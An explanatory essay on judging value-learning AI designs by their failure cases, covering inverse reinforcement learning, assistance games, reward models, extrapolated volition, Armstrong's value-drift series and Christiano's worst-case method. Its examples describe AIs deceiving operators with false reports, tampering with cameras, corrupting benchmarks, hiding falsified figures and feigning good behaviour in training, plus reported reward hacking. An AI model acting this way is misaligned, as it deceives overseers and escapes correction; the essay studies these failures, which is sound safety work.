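# Judging value-learning AI designs by their failure cases

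## What a value-learning design is and what counts as its failure

A value-learning design is a plan for an AI that infers what people want from evidence, such as their words, choices and corrections, and then acts on what it infers. An AI that follows such a plan is a *value learner*. Its designers specify how it infers a goal rather than the goal itself. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea under this name in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. LessWrong's wiki entry *value learning* presents his proposal alongside several older schemes for building human values into a machine, most of them from 2004 to 2010. Critics usually test value-learning designs by describing cases in which the designs go wrong. Many of these cases are unlikely, and many look too obvious for any builder to overlook, so people disagree about what they prove.

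### Why have a machine learn values

The alternative is to write the goal down. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then having an intelligent system bring about as many of those emotions as it could. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) points out that the best way to score highly on this goal is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal doesn't specify the figures' size or moral worth, so the system doesn't take either into account. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one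 of those variables.

Designers would naturally try to patch the goal, but each patch blocks one method and leaves the system maximising the same count. If they require that the emotions come from actual humans, the system might drug people. If they then forbid drugs, it might stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) traces the difficulty to two sources. The first is that human values are specific, so a complete list is hard to write. The second is Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

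Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write down a correct rule for what a cat looks like, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples, and perhaps they can train a machine to learn values in a similar way. A machine could understand its makers' intentions and still not act on them unless they had built it to, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adds that learning leaves the programmers some room for feedback and correction. He also notes that, unlike in learning ordinary facts, a machine learning values already has some, and these can affect how it learns others.

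### The four pieces of a value learner

Suppose a household robot clears the kitchen table every evening for a woman named Ruth. The table often has old newspapers on it, and nobody has told the robot what to do with them.

The robot needs a *set of candidate goals with probabilities*. For simplicity, suppose there are two. Under "bare", Ruth wants a clear table and has no use for the papers. Under "keep", she wants the papers. The designers give "bare" an initial probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.3.

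The design also needs an *observation model*, which specifies how what people do and say depends on what they want. It treats Ruth's wants as *latent preferences*, hidden facts for which her words and actions are evidence. Suppose the designers assume that Ruth will move a newspaper to the shelf on six evenings out of ten if "keep" is right, and on one evening out of ten if "bare" is right. The robot has no independent way of knowing these numbers.

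Real observation models are much harder to write. Rohin Shah lists some of the reasons in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A person who asks for a cup of coffee probably believes there is reasonably priced coffee nearby, so the request carries information beyond its literal meaning. Most of what people do is also a small step in some larger plan, far from anything they value for itself, and many options never occur to them. The robot also has to draw conclusions about things it has never seen Ruth handle, such as theatre programmes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring some values from others. For example, if Ruth keeps newspapers for the recipes, she probably wants to keep cooking magazines too.

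The next part is an *updating rule*, normally Bayes's rule. One evening Ruth moves a newspaper to the shelf. The robot multiplies each goal's starting probability by the chance of that act under that goal, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "keep" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "bare". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.25, gives new probabilities of 0.72 for "keep" and 0.28 for "bare".

The last piece is a *rule for choosing actions* while the robot is still unsure. Armstrong writes it as

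$$\arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid e, a) \left( \sum_{u \in U} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w) \right)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $e$ is the evidence so far, and $w$ is a world, one complete way things could turn out. Each $u$ is a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function that gives every world a number, and $C(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the correct one. The inner sum scores a world by averaging the numbers that the candidate goals give it, each weighted by the goal's probability of being correct in that world. The outer sum averages these scores over the worlds that the action might lead to. *Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's agent similarly, as weighing each possible future by the chance of bringing it about and by the probabilities the goals would have if that future came to pass.

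With some invented values for the newspapers, the rule gives the following.

| Action | Value if "bare" is right | Value if "keep" is right | Expected value before the observation | Expected value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle the papers | 5 | −10 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| Put them on the shelf | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.44 |
| Ask Ruth, then do what suits her answer | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.28 |

Asking loses one point because it interrupts her, and the table assumes that she answers truthfully. The robot asks at the start. After one observation, it shelves the papers without asking because the answer is no longer worth the interruption. Recycling has the lowest expected value even at the start, when "bare" is the more probable goal, because the loss would be large if "bare" were wrong.

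In Armstrong's formula, the probability that a goal is correct depends on the world $w$, which includes whatever answer Ruth gives. In a world where she says "keep them", the probability of "keep" is 1. Armstrong uses "correct" without taking a position on whether there are moral truths. For him, a moral fact is one that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its morality. The designers decide what counts as evidence about Ruth and what it is evidence of. If their model does not match how Ruth or the world works, the design has a *misspecification*.

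### Four families of designs

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the inverse problem as recovering the reward function from an expert's demonstrations, and calls it ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Practical methods therefore add assumptions to single out one answer. The method has been in practical use since at least *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which infers travellers' preferences from their trips over a network of about 200 million road segments. Google's engineers used the learned rewards to answer live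 routing requests, and for driving they report about 16% more exact matches with the routes people chose. More recently, in *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the recovered reward as program code that a person can inspect. A robot using this method would watch Ruth's evenings and settle on the reward that best explained them.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. That function depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows at first. Ruth can teach the robot on purpose, and the robot has a reason to ask questions, because its reward depends on what she wants and not on how she rates it. The assistant needs a good model of human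 behaviour and must plan while uncertain about the goal, which quickly comes to require a great deal of computation. Most earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and tested it with human players. It is working research software, still a long way from an assistant for general use, and they envision applying the method to language models in the future.

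*Reward models trained on human feedback* are the family closest to the chatbots of 2026. People compare an AI's outputs, a network learns from their judgements to score outputs, and the developers then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. The four pieces are still there in a reduced form. The observation model is usually a formula that turns a difference in score into a probability of preference,

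$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of one point means that people will pick $A$ about 73% of the time. In place of a spread of candidate goals, developers usually keep a single fitted score. Laidlaw and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback, together with its variants and the stages before it, the dominant way of training general assistants, and they complain that it does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about the user's goals. Human preferences remain part of the process in 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". That establishes the use of human preferences and not the exact machinery,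 since a developer can also train on preferences without a separate reward model.

*Extrapolated volition* aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him. Likewise, Ruth may tell the robot to throw out the whole pile, not knowing it contains an unopened cheque. Yudkowsky's full proposal covers all of humanity and acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. It also tracks how unpredictable the extrapolation is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The proposal has not been built. Yudkowsky describes the step that turns knowledge of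 Fred into Fred's volition as "something complicated", and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article, says the proposal is not meant for anyone's first advanced AI. It would probably have to run on top of a system that already understood what people mean, and that system would itself need a working goal learner.

### Failures, and what people mean by "obvious"

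A *failure mode* is a general way in which a design can produce a bad result. A *failure case* is a described situation in which it does. In an example from Soares, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saves to benefit the operator, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what she observes in the second case, though she would hardly prefer it if she knew the facts. The failure mode is that the design ranks outcomes by what the operator observes, and the abandonment of the friend is a failure case.

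It is also an *illustrative failure case*, meaning that a critic offers it to show a flaw in the design without claiming that this particular case is likely. Soares's point does not depend on how often people will ask an AI to hide their friends. The best-known example in the field is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. People who cite it are not predicting that this will happen.

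A value-learning design can produce a bad result without being flawed. Suppose Ruth moved that newspaper only to wipe the table and has no use for it. The robot now assigns "keep" a probability of 0.72 and puts the papers on her shelf, which she didn't want. The designers may still have made no mistake, since their model gave such an evening a one-in-ten chance.

How bad a design is *on average* is a separate matter again. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility function $\tilde{u}$ and the designer's true one $\dot{u}$, after putting both on a common scale:

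$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot{u} - \tilde{u}|\,\big]$$

The expectation is over what would happen in the true environment $\mu$ given how the agent behaves. A situation with a gap of 10 and a probability of one in ten thousand adds only 0.001 to the expectation. A very rare failure can therefore be real and barely change the average.

People call a failure case "obvious" in three different senses, which causes confusion. They may mean that the case is *easy to think of*, so somebody on the project would raise it before building anything. They may mean that the result is *plainly bad*, so nobody needs an argument that something went wrong, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Or they may mean that the failure is *easy to avoid*, because the builders know of a change that removes it without introducing a similar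 one.

A failure can be plainly bad and still be hard to foresee or avoid. The animatronic figures are plainly bad, yet Hibbard published the proposal that leads to them in 2001 and acknowledged the flaw in 2012. They are easy to think of once someone has mentioned them, but the patches described earlier show that they are not so easy to avoid. Soares worries about insights that are "too obvious" for people to notice. For example, someone assembling examples of happy humans for a value learner could well leave out mechanical imitations labelled as worthless, since no human would need telling. Armstrong says that one mistake in his own subject is obvious in a toy model but still easy to make without realising it.

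Can we still learn anything about a design from a failure case that is very unlikely, or so obvious that any builder would avoid it?

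## Settling what the design claims and what an unlikely failure can refute

We can learn a lot about a design from an improbable failure, but how much depends on what the designers claimed. Suppose Ruth's robot treats anything that happens to a newspaper as Ruth's doing. Once in ten years, a nephew visits and drops three of her papers in the bin. The designers' model gives each such act a probability of 0.05 if "keep" is right and 0.5 if "bare" is right, so each binned paper divides the odds on "keep" by ten. After three papers, the probability of "keep" falls from 0.72 to about 0.003. With the values from the earlier table, recycling is now worth about 4.96 and asking about 4.00, so the robot recycles the whole pile without asking, even though Ruth wanted those papers.

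If the designers claimed that the robot never throws out anything Ruth wants, they were wrong. Their claim has the form

$$\forall w \in W:\ \text{the robot behaves acceptably in } w$$

where $W$ is the set of situations the claim covers. One situation in $W$ where the robot misbehaves makes the claim false, and its probability doesn't come into it. The designers can reply that they only meant households where nobody but Ruth touches the papers. That may rescue them, but they are now making a smaller claim, and buyers with nephews have learned something.

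Suppose instead they claimed that the robot goes wrong on fewer than one evening in a thousand. One bad evening in ten years is about one in 3,650, which is consistent with that claim. To refute it, a critic would have to show that such evenings are more common than they seem, perhaps because cleaners and guests also move newspapers. The accuracy figure for Google's route planner is the same kind of claim, and one driver sent on an absurd detour would not refute it.

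The designers might only have claimed that watching what people do with their belongings is a promising basis for a household robot. The nephew's case doesn't refute this either, but it shows that the robot will need some way of telling who moved what. Most claims anyone can make for extrapolated volition are similarly modest, because nobody has built it. But its supporters can also make the much stronger claim that we could trust whatever values the extrapolation arrived at.

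### A wish to be more altruistic

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, argues that he has no reason to trust his own extrapolated volition, let alone humanity's. He imagines a series of selves, each with the values that the previous one wanted to have:

1. Armstrong as he is today wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His next self wants to go further. He becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
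3. The third self wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. Sentience has no clear definition and seems an arbitrary place to stop, so the fourth self includes all living things.
5. Viruses blur the line between living and non-living. The fifth self decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty.
6. Anything might be beautiful to the right beholder, so the sixth self values everything.
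7. The seventh self is horrified that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong calls this drift possible but not inevitable, and says it could equally end in complete indifference. The possibility is enough for his purpose because he is arguing against trusting the extrapolation. He grants that a person might trust the self they want to be to do the right things, but he worries that this self may not want to become the right person, especially several steps later.

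He expects the objection that the seventh self's values have a special standing because he would reach them by a path he wanted to follow. He answers that torture could probably make him accept any values, so the fact that some values grew out of his present ones isn't a reason to favor them. He also wants to change the path now that he knows where it ends. He would let his initial values dominate in any large conflict.

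In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky imagined showing the series to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation shouldn't work. The AI registers the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In a continuation by a commenter called cousin_it, the human admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe. The joke contains a real objection, since the case shows a designer that something went wrong somewhere but not what to change.

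Other commenters did name a step, but they disagreed about which. Manfred picked the first, because "more altruism" isn't specific enough to preserve anyone's values, while bartimaeus objected to the fourth self, because a blurry boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. Another commenter, moridinamael, pointed out that valuing all worthwhile things just means valuing all valuable things, which is circular. Only the last step seemed outright wrong to lukstafi. The ending was also rejected by passive_fist, because living things carry genetic information that took billions of years to evolve, and anyone who valued everything would want to preserve it.

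Armstrong replied that the example was "purely illustrative of the general idea", and he told passive_fist to substitute another drift if this one didn't work. That is a fair answer to complaints about a single step. His readers' disagreement also helps him a little, because it suggests that the rule Yudkowsky's AI would need is hard to write. But somebody still has to supply a series whose steps are all believable, and several steps in this one are weak. Years later a commenter called seed described a more convincing drift. No human brain can hold all knowledge, so the AI must choose which facts to give the extrapolated person and in what order. That person might come to care more about others after a hundred heartwarming stories, or less after a hundred stories about people's cruelty.

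Lukas_Gloor made a different objection, that an unwelcome endpoint may be moral growth. Armstrong's series reminded him of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. He may be right about where the argument leads, but he is wrong to be appalled. An early self may also fail to see what his own values imply, and might find those implications just as absurd. Another commenter, Pablo, cited results in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare, that every theory in the field violates at least one highly intuitive requirement. If so, even a faultless extrapolation would probably shock us somewhere. Vratko_Polak compared Armstrong to children who notice that adults care more about work and less about play, and then look for a safe solution to the "problem of growing up".

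Armstrong took the comparison seriously, replying that he and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were considering whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow beings with the intelligence of adults and the preferences of children. Still, the objection shows that his argument assumes his present values are decisive, since the seventh self's plan counts as a failure because he rejects it now. Lukas_Gloor agreed that if a real system produced this series, something had almost certainly gone wrong, but he would base that judgment on the bad reasoning at each step rather than on the conclusion. His approach would again require a rule for judging the steps.

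Armstrong also suggested counting the endpoints, a check that doesn't depend on disliking any particular one. If people with very different values all end up in a few places, the process determines the outcome more than their values do. When cousin_it remarked that this might instead mean that objective morality exists, Armstrong asked him to suppose there were ten trillion starting points and a thousand endpoints. Armstrong argued that a thousand is too many for a single moral truth, and so few that the process must be flawed. The commenter gjm questioned whether so few endpoints would imply a flaw, since optimisation often has far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points.

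The third objection is that the "coherent" part of coherent extrapolated volition would filter out such a drift. moridinamael argued that each self is supposed to think more clearly than the last and so should catch earlier mistakes, and that the first self would have to approve the second before the process continued. TsviBT took "coherent" to mean that the system acts only on what a person would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. An end to involuntary death would almost certainly qualify, while concern for other species would be less certain to qualify the simpler their brains were. TsviBT's reading is close to the agreement condition in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal.

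Armstrong answered neither of them, but he did reply to bogdanb, who had understood the proposal to be about what we would want if we were much smarter. Armstrong pointed out that it also covers what we would want if we were more the people we wanted to be, and this clause starts the drift he describes. bogdanb then asked whether that means the person we want to be now or the person a much smarter version of us would want to be. If it means the latter, the series is a case against a different design.

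Requiring the person's approval also has a drawback. As nigerweiss pointed out, if the AI may never make a change whose foreseeable results the person finds objectionable today, a profoundly racist person will never get a version of their values that isn't racist. He suggested a compromise that limits the chain to two or three steps. Requiring different extrapolations to agree also helps only if they go wrong in different directions. If most paths lead to the same few endpoints, as Armstrong feared, the extrapolations could agree on a bad one. Armstrong's series is therefore a good reason not to trust a process that only follows each self's wishes about the next. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's full proposal, because Armstrong never shows that the drift could still happen when the extrapolations have to agree.

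### A procedure for finding failures

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes how he routinely searches for such cases. He wants to avoid building an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how both change with size. Christiano looks for a training method that would work regardless of those facts. He therefore applies a *worst-case standard*, rejecting a method if any plausible story leads from it to severe misbehaviour. He also rejects uncompetitive methods, meaning those whose users would fall behind people who trained AI without such care.

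His procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Tell a story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive AI. If no story comes to mind, specify the method more precisely, which makes failures easier to find.
3. Add detail to the story until it either holds up or contradicts itself or something we know about the world.
4. If the story holds up, revise the method or think of a new one. If it doesn't, throw it out. Sometimes a story fails only because of an assumption about the world, and then the assumption should be written down.
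5. Start again. If a precise method survives, implement it and see how it works in practice. If every method fails, try to combine the stories into an explanation of why the problem may be impossible.

Christiano would also count that last result as a kind of victory. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. Many people told him this was far too optimistic, since surely any algorithm will misbehave under some conditions. He answered that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one.

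His reasons for working this way are largely practical. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it actually behaves, and he can use simple or extreme toy cases because the method is supposed to work in those too. Neither reason requires the failure stories to be likely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. A comment on the essay gives convenience as one such reason, because the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. Only assuming that the problem never comes up is simpler.

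One commenter on Christiano's post wrote the goal as a formula. In symbols, it is to establish

$$\exists\, d\ \ \forall w \in W_{\text{plausible}}:\ \text{safe}(d, w)$$

that is, to find a design $d$ that is safe in every plausible world $w$. Nobody can check every world, so the researcher keeps a list of troublesome ones, which starts out empty. He proposes a design, looks for a world where it fails and adds that world to the list. Then he looks for a design that is safe in all the listed worlds, and repeats. In this procedure an improbable story does more than dispose of one design, because every later design has to cope with it too.

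Another reader pointed out that the search stops when people can't think of a failure, even though one may still exist. Christiano replied that this hardly matters until someone has a method for which nobody can think of a failure, and he thought that was a long way off. Once such a method exists, he said, researchers should try to explain why they can't find a failure, and should probably prioritize applied work. He doesn't expect a literal proof of safety.

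### Three methods and the stories against them

Christiano's first example is training by human feedback. An AI observes the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would score well. In Christiano's story, the AI's predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do, so it can represent plans that gain influence in ways no human would notice. Some of these plans use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction. The fiction can look better than any real future, so the search picks a plan that produces it.

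This is the failure from Soares's example of the abandoned friend, in which a design ranks outcomes by what people observe. Christiano tests the story by making it more specific. The AI might set configuration files so that they create a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or it might be asked to design a computing cluster and corrupt the benchmarks of the cluster's performance. He thinks something like this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He rejects the method because the story doesn't contradict anything he knows.

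A plan that no human could notice is hard to picture, so one of Christiano's readers made up an example in which everyone is less intelligent. Very dim goblins build an AI about as clever as an average human to assemble flat-pack furniture. They rate each video by how much assembled furniture they can see, and they don't notice if pieces change while something blocks their view. The AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and gets a high rating. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic. They also keep restocking the office, without knowing why its furniture disappears.

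The second example, *iterated amplification*, gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they would have missed. In Christiano's story, the AI has learned a model of the world from a huge number of videos. The model also predicts events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer, and these predictions are economically valuable. The process that found the model was too big to break into pieces for the assistants, so they can't extract the model's information about those off-screen events. People fall behind if they refuse to rely on the model, but if they do rely on it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view tamper with the cameras, leaving the raters no better off than they were without assistants.

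A commenter called Ofer described a way that any competitive scheme relying on helper AIs could fail. Such a scheme needs a helper that is capable enough to be useful and also either too weak to be dangerous or simple enough for people to check without further helpers, but such a helper may not exist. Ofer compared this with human evolution, where the first mammal was harmless but useless for the job, humans might be useful but are not harmless, and nothing in between seems to have been both useful and harmless.

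*Imitative generalisation*, the third example in *My research methodology*, tries to avoid the hidden knowledge by looking for a model of the world that people can understand. The search favours models that seem plausible to a human and also let the human predict the data. In simplified form, it gives a model $M$ the score

$$\log P(M) + \log P(\text{data} \mid M)$$

where the first term measures how plausible $M$ is before anyone looks at the data and the second how well it predicts them. Now suppose the AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, and reads the recorded videos directly off the simulated computer that stores them. To match these predictions, the human's model must include all the facts about atoms. Further facts about how atoms make up people and cameras would lower the first term and leave the second unchanged, so the search leaves them out. But those are the facts people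 need in order to tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

On closer inspection, Christiano found that this story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of the physics of a world that includes the computer itself. As told, then, the story refuted nothing. He altered it so that the AI reasons about some parts of the world roughly and at a high level, but still with concepts that are lower-level than ours, or just alien and simpler. The same difficulty came back without the contradiction, and he returned to improving or replacing the method. One reader still couldn't see how it led to severe misbehaviour, since people would surely notice that their model was uninformative about the things they cared about and send the AI back to search for a better one. The objection looks sound to me as far as the written story goes, because the story explains why the human's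 model would be unhelpful but not why anyone would keep trusting it.

### How plausible a story has to be

The worst-case standard depends heavily on the word "plausible". Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how he could tell when a story was compelling enough to send him back to look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as basically plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so his bar is low. Another commenter proposed a scale of five attitudes, which differ in what it takes to satisfy a designer:

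| Attitude | The designer is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | there is a story about how the design works |
| Typical-case alignment | after a hard search for failures, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment | a hard search finds no plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | a hard search finds no failure that is logically and physically possible |
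| Security mindset | in addition, there is a written argument that the design won't fail, from concrete and very probable premises |

Ruth's nephew would stop a designer with the worst-case attitude but wouldn't bother one with the typical-case attitude. The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for naive alignment and the better ones to reach the typical case. He also pointed out that Christiano's method becomes ordinary paranoia if the standard of plausibility is loose, and typical-case alignment if it is strict. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum but saw no need to draw a firm line, as long as the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time. He regarded the security mindset as a more distant stopping point, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory on the way there.

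A low bar for failure stories can make the method useless for comparing designs. The commenter who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter thought that one story would work against almost any design. Designers can't consider every circumstance, so training may produce a rule of thumb that works in all the ones they considered and fails in one they didn't. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that he would ask what the AI learned, why training would produce that and not something else, and why it would lead the AI to kill people. He admitted that he can only ask for more detail a limited number of times before accepting a story, since nobody can fill in a billion parameters one by one. The commenter replied that the method takes a good deal of intuition, and that he couldn't apply it himself.

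It is also unclear whether a very low probability is ever a good enough reason to dismiss a failure story. One commenter on *My research methodology* had designed an agent with safety interlocks, which make it less capable in specific ways so that people can keep control of it. He could still describe a disaster in which the agent destroys the interlocks because it wrongly predicts that its action will leave them intact and produce more paperclips than any other. He wanted to assume this mistake was very improbable and dismiss the story. Christiano's procedure allows assumptions about the world, but a designer who counts "this is very unlikely" as one of them has replaced a claim about all plausible cases with a claim about typical cases, and should say so.

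Some readers complained that real neural networks don't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. Christiano expects powerful models to be messy, but also to contain steps resembling logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking, and he knew of no proposal that relied on that complexity for safety. He also pointed to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. Wei Dai asked why that comparison didn't make him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems, and these systems fail mostly because people don't give security enough priority.

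### Strange failure or the default

Christiano originally wrote that egregious misalignment felt like an extreme and somewhat strange failure, and that it should be possible to avoid it whatever the facts about neural networks. One commenter found this failure entirely natural, perhaps because of *convergent instrumental goals*, the idea that an AI with almost any aim would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Another called the wording bizarre, since he and Christiano agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimising for almost anything. A newcomer might conclude from the wording that an AI would behave this way only if somebody added special code.

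A third commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet anyone could reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. The "default" can therefore mean what happens across all possible designs or what happens with the designs people actually build. He credited Ben Garfinkel with the argument that a fact about most possible AIs doesn't show that we are likely to build one of them. He didn't think AI was just like bridge building, but he wanted the case for worry to rest on the specific technical reasons he listed.

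The reply was that the comparison relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall, which nobody could yet do for AI. Someone else asked whether bridges hadn't collapsed quite often for thousands of years before engineers had exact models. Both replies make the analogy less reassuring, since we can't infer much about a new field from a good record in a mature one. But it's still true that we can't work out how often real projects will fail from a count of possible designs alone.

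Christiano changed the sentence and explained his meaning with a different comparison, in which unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. That may well be the default for carelessly written software, but it is an extreme failure that better code should be able to prevent. One reader objected that sitting on a live grenade is preventable too, so it means very little to call a failure preventable. Christiano replied that he wanted to claim only that the failure was preventable. He thought it could be avoided however the facts about AI turned out, but he was not as confident that anyone could build a bridge that would stand even in the worst case.

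The worst-case standard doesn't require settling this disagreement, since it rejects a design for an unlikely failure as readily as for a common one. Christiano considers some of his failure stories much more likely than others. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described a warehouse AI that cares about the figures reaching its data centre and not about the deliveries. It falsifies the figures once, people catch it, and the incident goes into its training data. The AI might then learn to stop falsifying figures, or it might learn to keep any record of the falsification from reaching the data centre. He also described an AI with some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, that behaves well in training so that future networks will resemble it. He called this "radically more speculative", but either failure would count against a training method that allowed it.

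*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that training environments used for production models have since led to egregious misalignment where reward hacking (getting high scores by unintended means) was present. The essay describes what developers have faced so far as the easy version of the problem. Severe misalignment is therefore no longer only hypothetical, but a few such results don't show how often it will occur in the systems people choose to build.

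## Working a failure case through to find where the fault lies

Christiano didn't notice that his story about simulated atoms contradicted itself until he worked out the details. For a value learner, this means writing down the rule the AI uses to choose an action and putting numbers into it. The design is flawed if the bad result follows from something the designers specified, but if it follows only from something the critic added while telling the story, the flaw is in the example.

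People who skip this step tend to argue past each other. In September 2016 Armstrong posted *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, which describes an AI instructed to create chocolate bars but given an incomplete definition of them. He expected it to adopt whatever definition made the bars easiest to create, perhaps any collection of more than one atom, and to keep a separate, accurate concept of chocolate for other purposes. A commenter replied that he had "rigged the example to explode" by assuming an underspecified term. The commenter said that all definitions are incomplete and that people don't exploit the gaps. Another asked whether the AI would actively rewrite its goal or just have no motive to complete it. Nobody could settle this from the post, because Armstrong hadn't said how the AI would choose between definitions. He promised to build practical examples so they could discuss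 the failures "more formally, instead of very nebulously".

### Cake or death

Armstrong had already worked through one example in a 2012 post, *Cake, or death!* An agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be correct: one gives it a point for every cake it gives someone, and the other gives it a point for every death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, but it can first ask its programmer which is better. Asking loses it no points, the answer settles the question, and the agent knows that it will do as the programmer says.

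An early version of the design gave each action the value

$$\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u \in U} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid e, a)$$

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths. These are worth 3 under the death goal and nothing under the cake goal, so their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A cake has an expected value of only 0.5.

If the agent asks, the programmer is equally likely to say "cake" or "death". If the programmer says "cake", the agent makes one cake, which it values at 0.5 because it gives the cake goal a weight of one half. If the programmer says "death", the agent causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, which is less than the 1.5 the agent assigns to causing three deaths without asking, so it causes the deaths without asking.

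The example has some suspicious features. No one would give an AI a goal of counting deaths, and the exchange rate of three deaths to one cake looks as if Armstrong picked it to get the result. So it is worth changing the numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of the cake goal, and let $c$ and $d$ be the most points the agent can earn under the cake goal and the death goal. The design then gives these values:

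$$\text{not asking} = \max\big(pc,\ (1-p)d\big)$$

$$\text{asking} = p \cdot pc + (1-p)\cdot(1-p)d$$

The value of asking is a weighted average of $pc$ and $(1-p)d$, and an average of two numbers is never more than the larger one. The agent therefore never gains by asking, whatever the numbers are. At best it is indifferent, and then even the smallest penalty for asking would stop it from asking. Armstrong's numbers make the result shocking, but it would be the same if we replaced the deaths with cups of tea.

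The fault is in the last term, $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, which is the probability that a goal is correct given the agent's current evidence and the action it is considering. This term leaves out the programmer's answer. In a future where the programmer has said "cake", the agent would be certain of the cake goal, but the formula still scores that future with the agent's present half-and-half goal. Armstrong's correction replaces the term with $P(C(u) \mid w)$, where the world $w$ includes the answer.

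| What happens if the agent asks | Probability | Scored by its present mixed goal | Scored by the goal it will then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer says "cake" and it makes one cake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The programmer says "death" and it causes three deaths | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Expected value of asking | | 1 | 2 |

Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the corrected agent asks.

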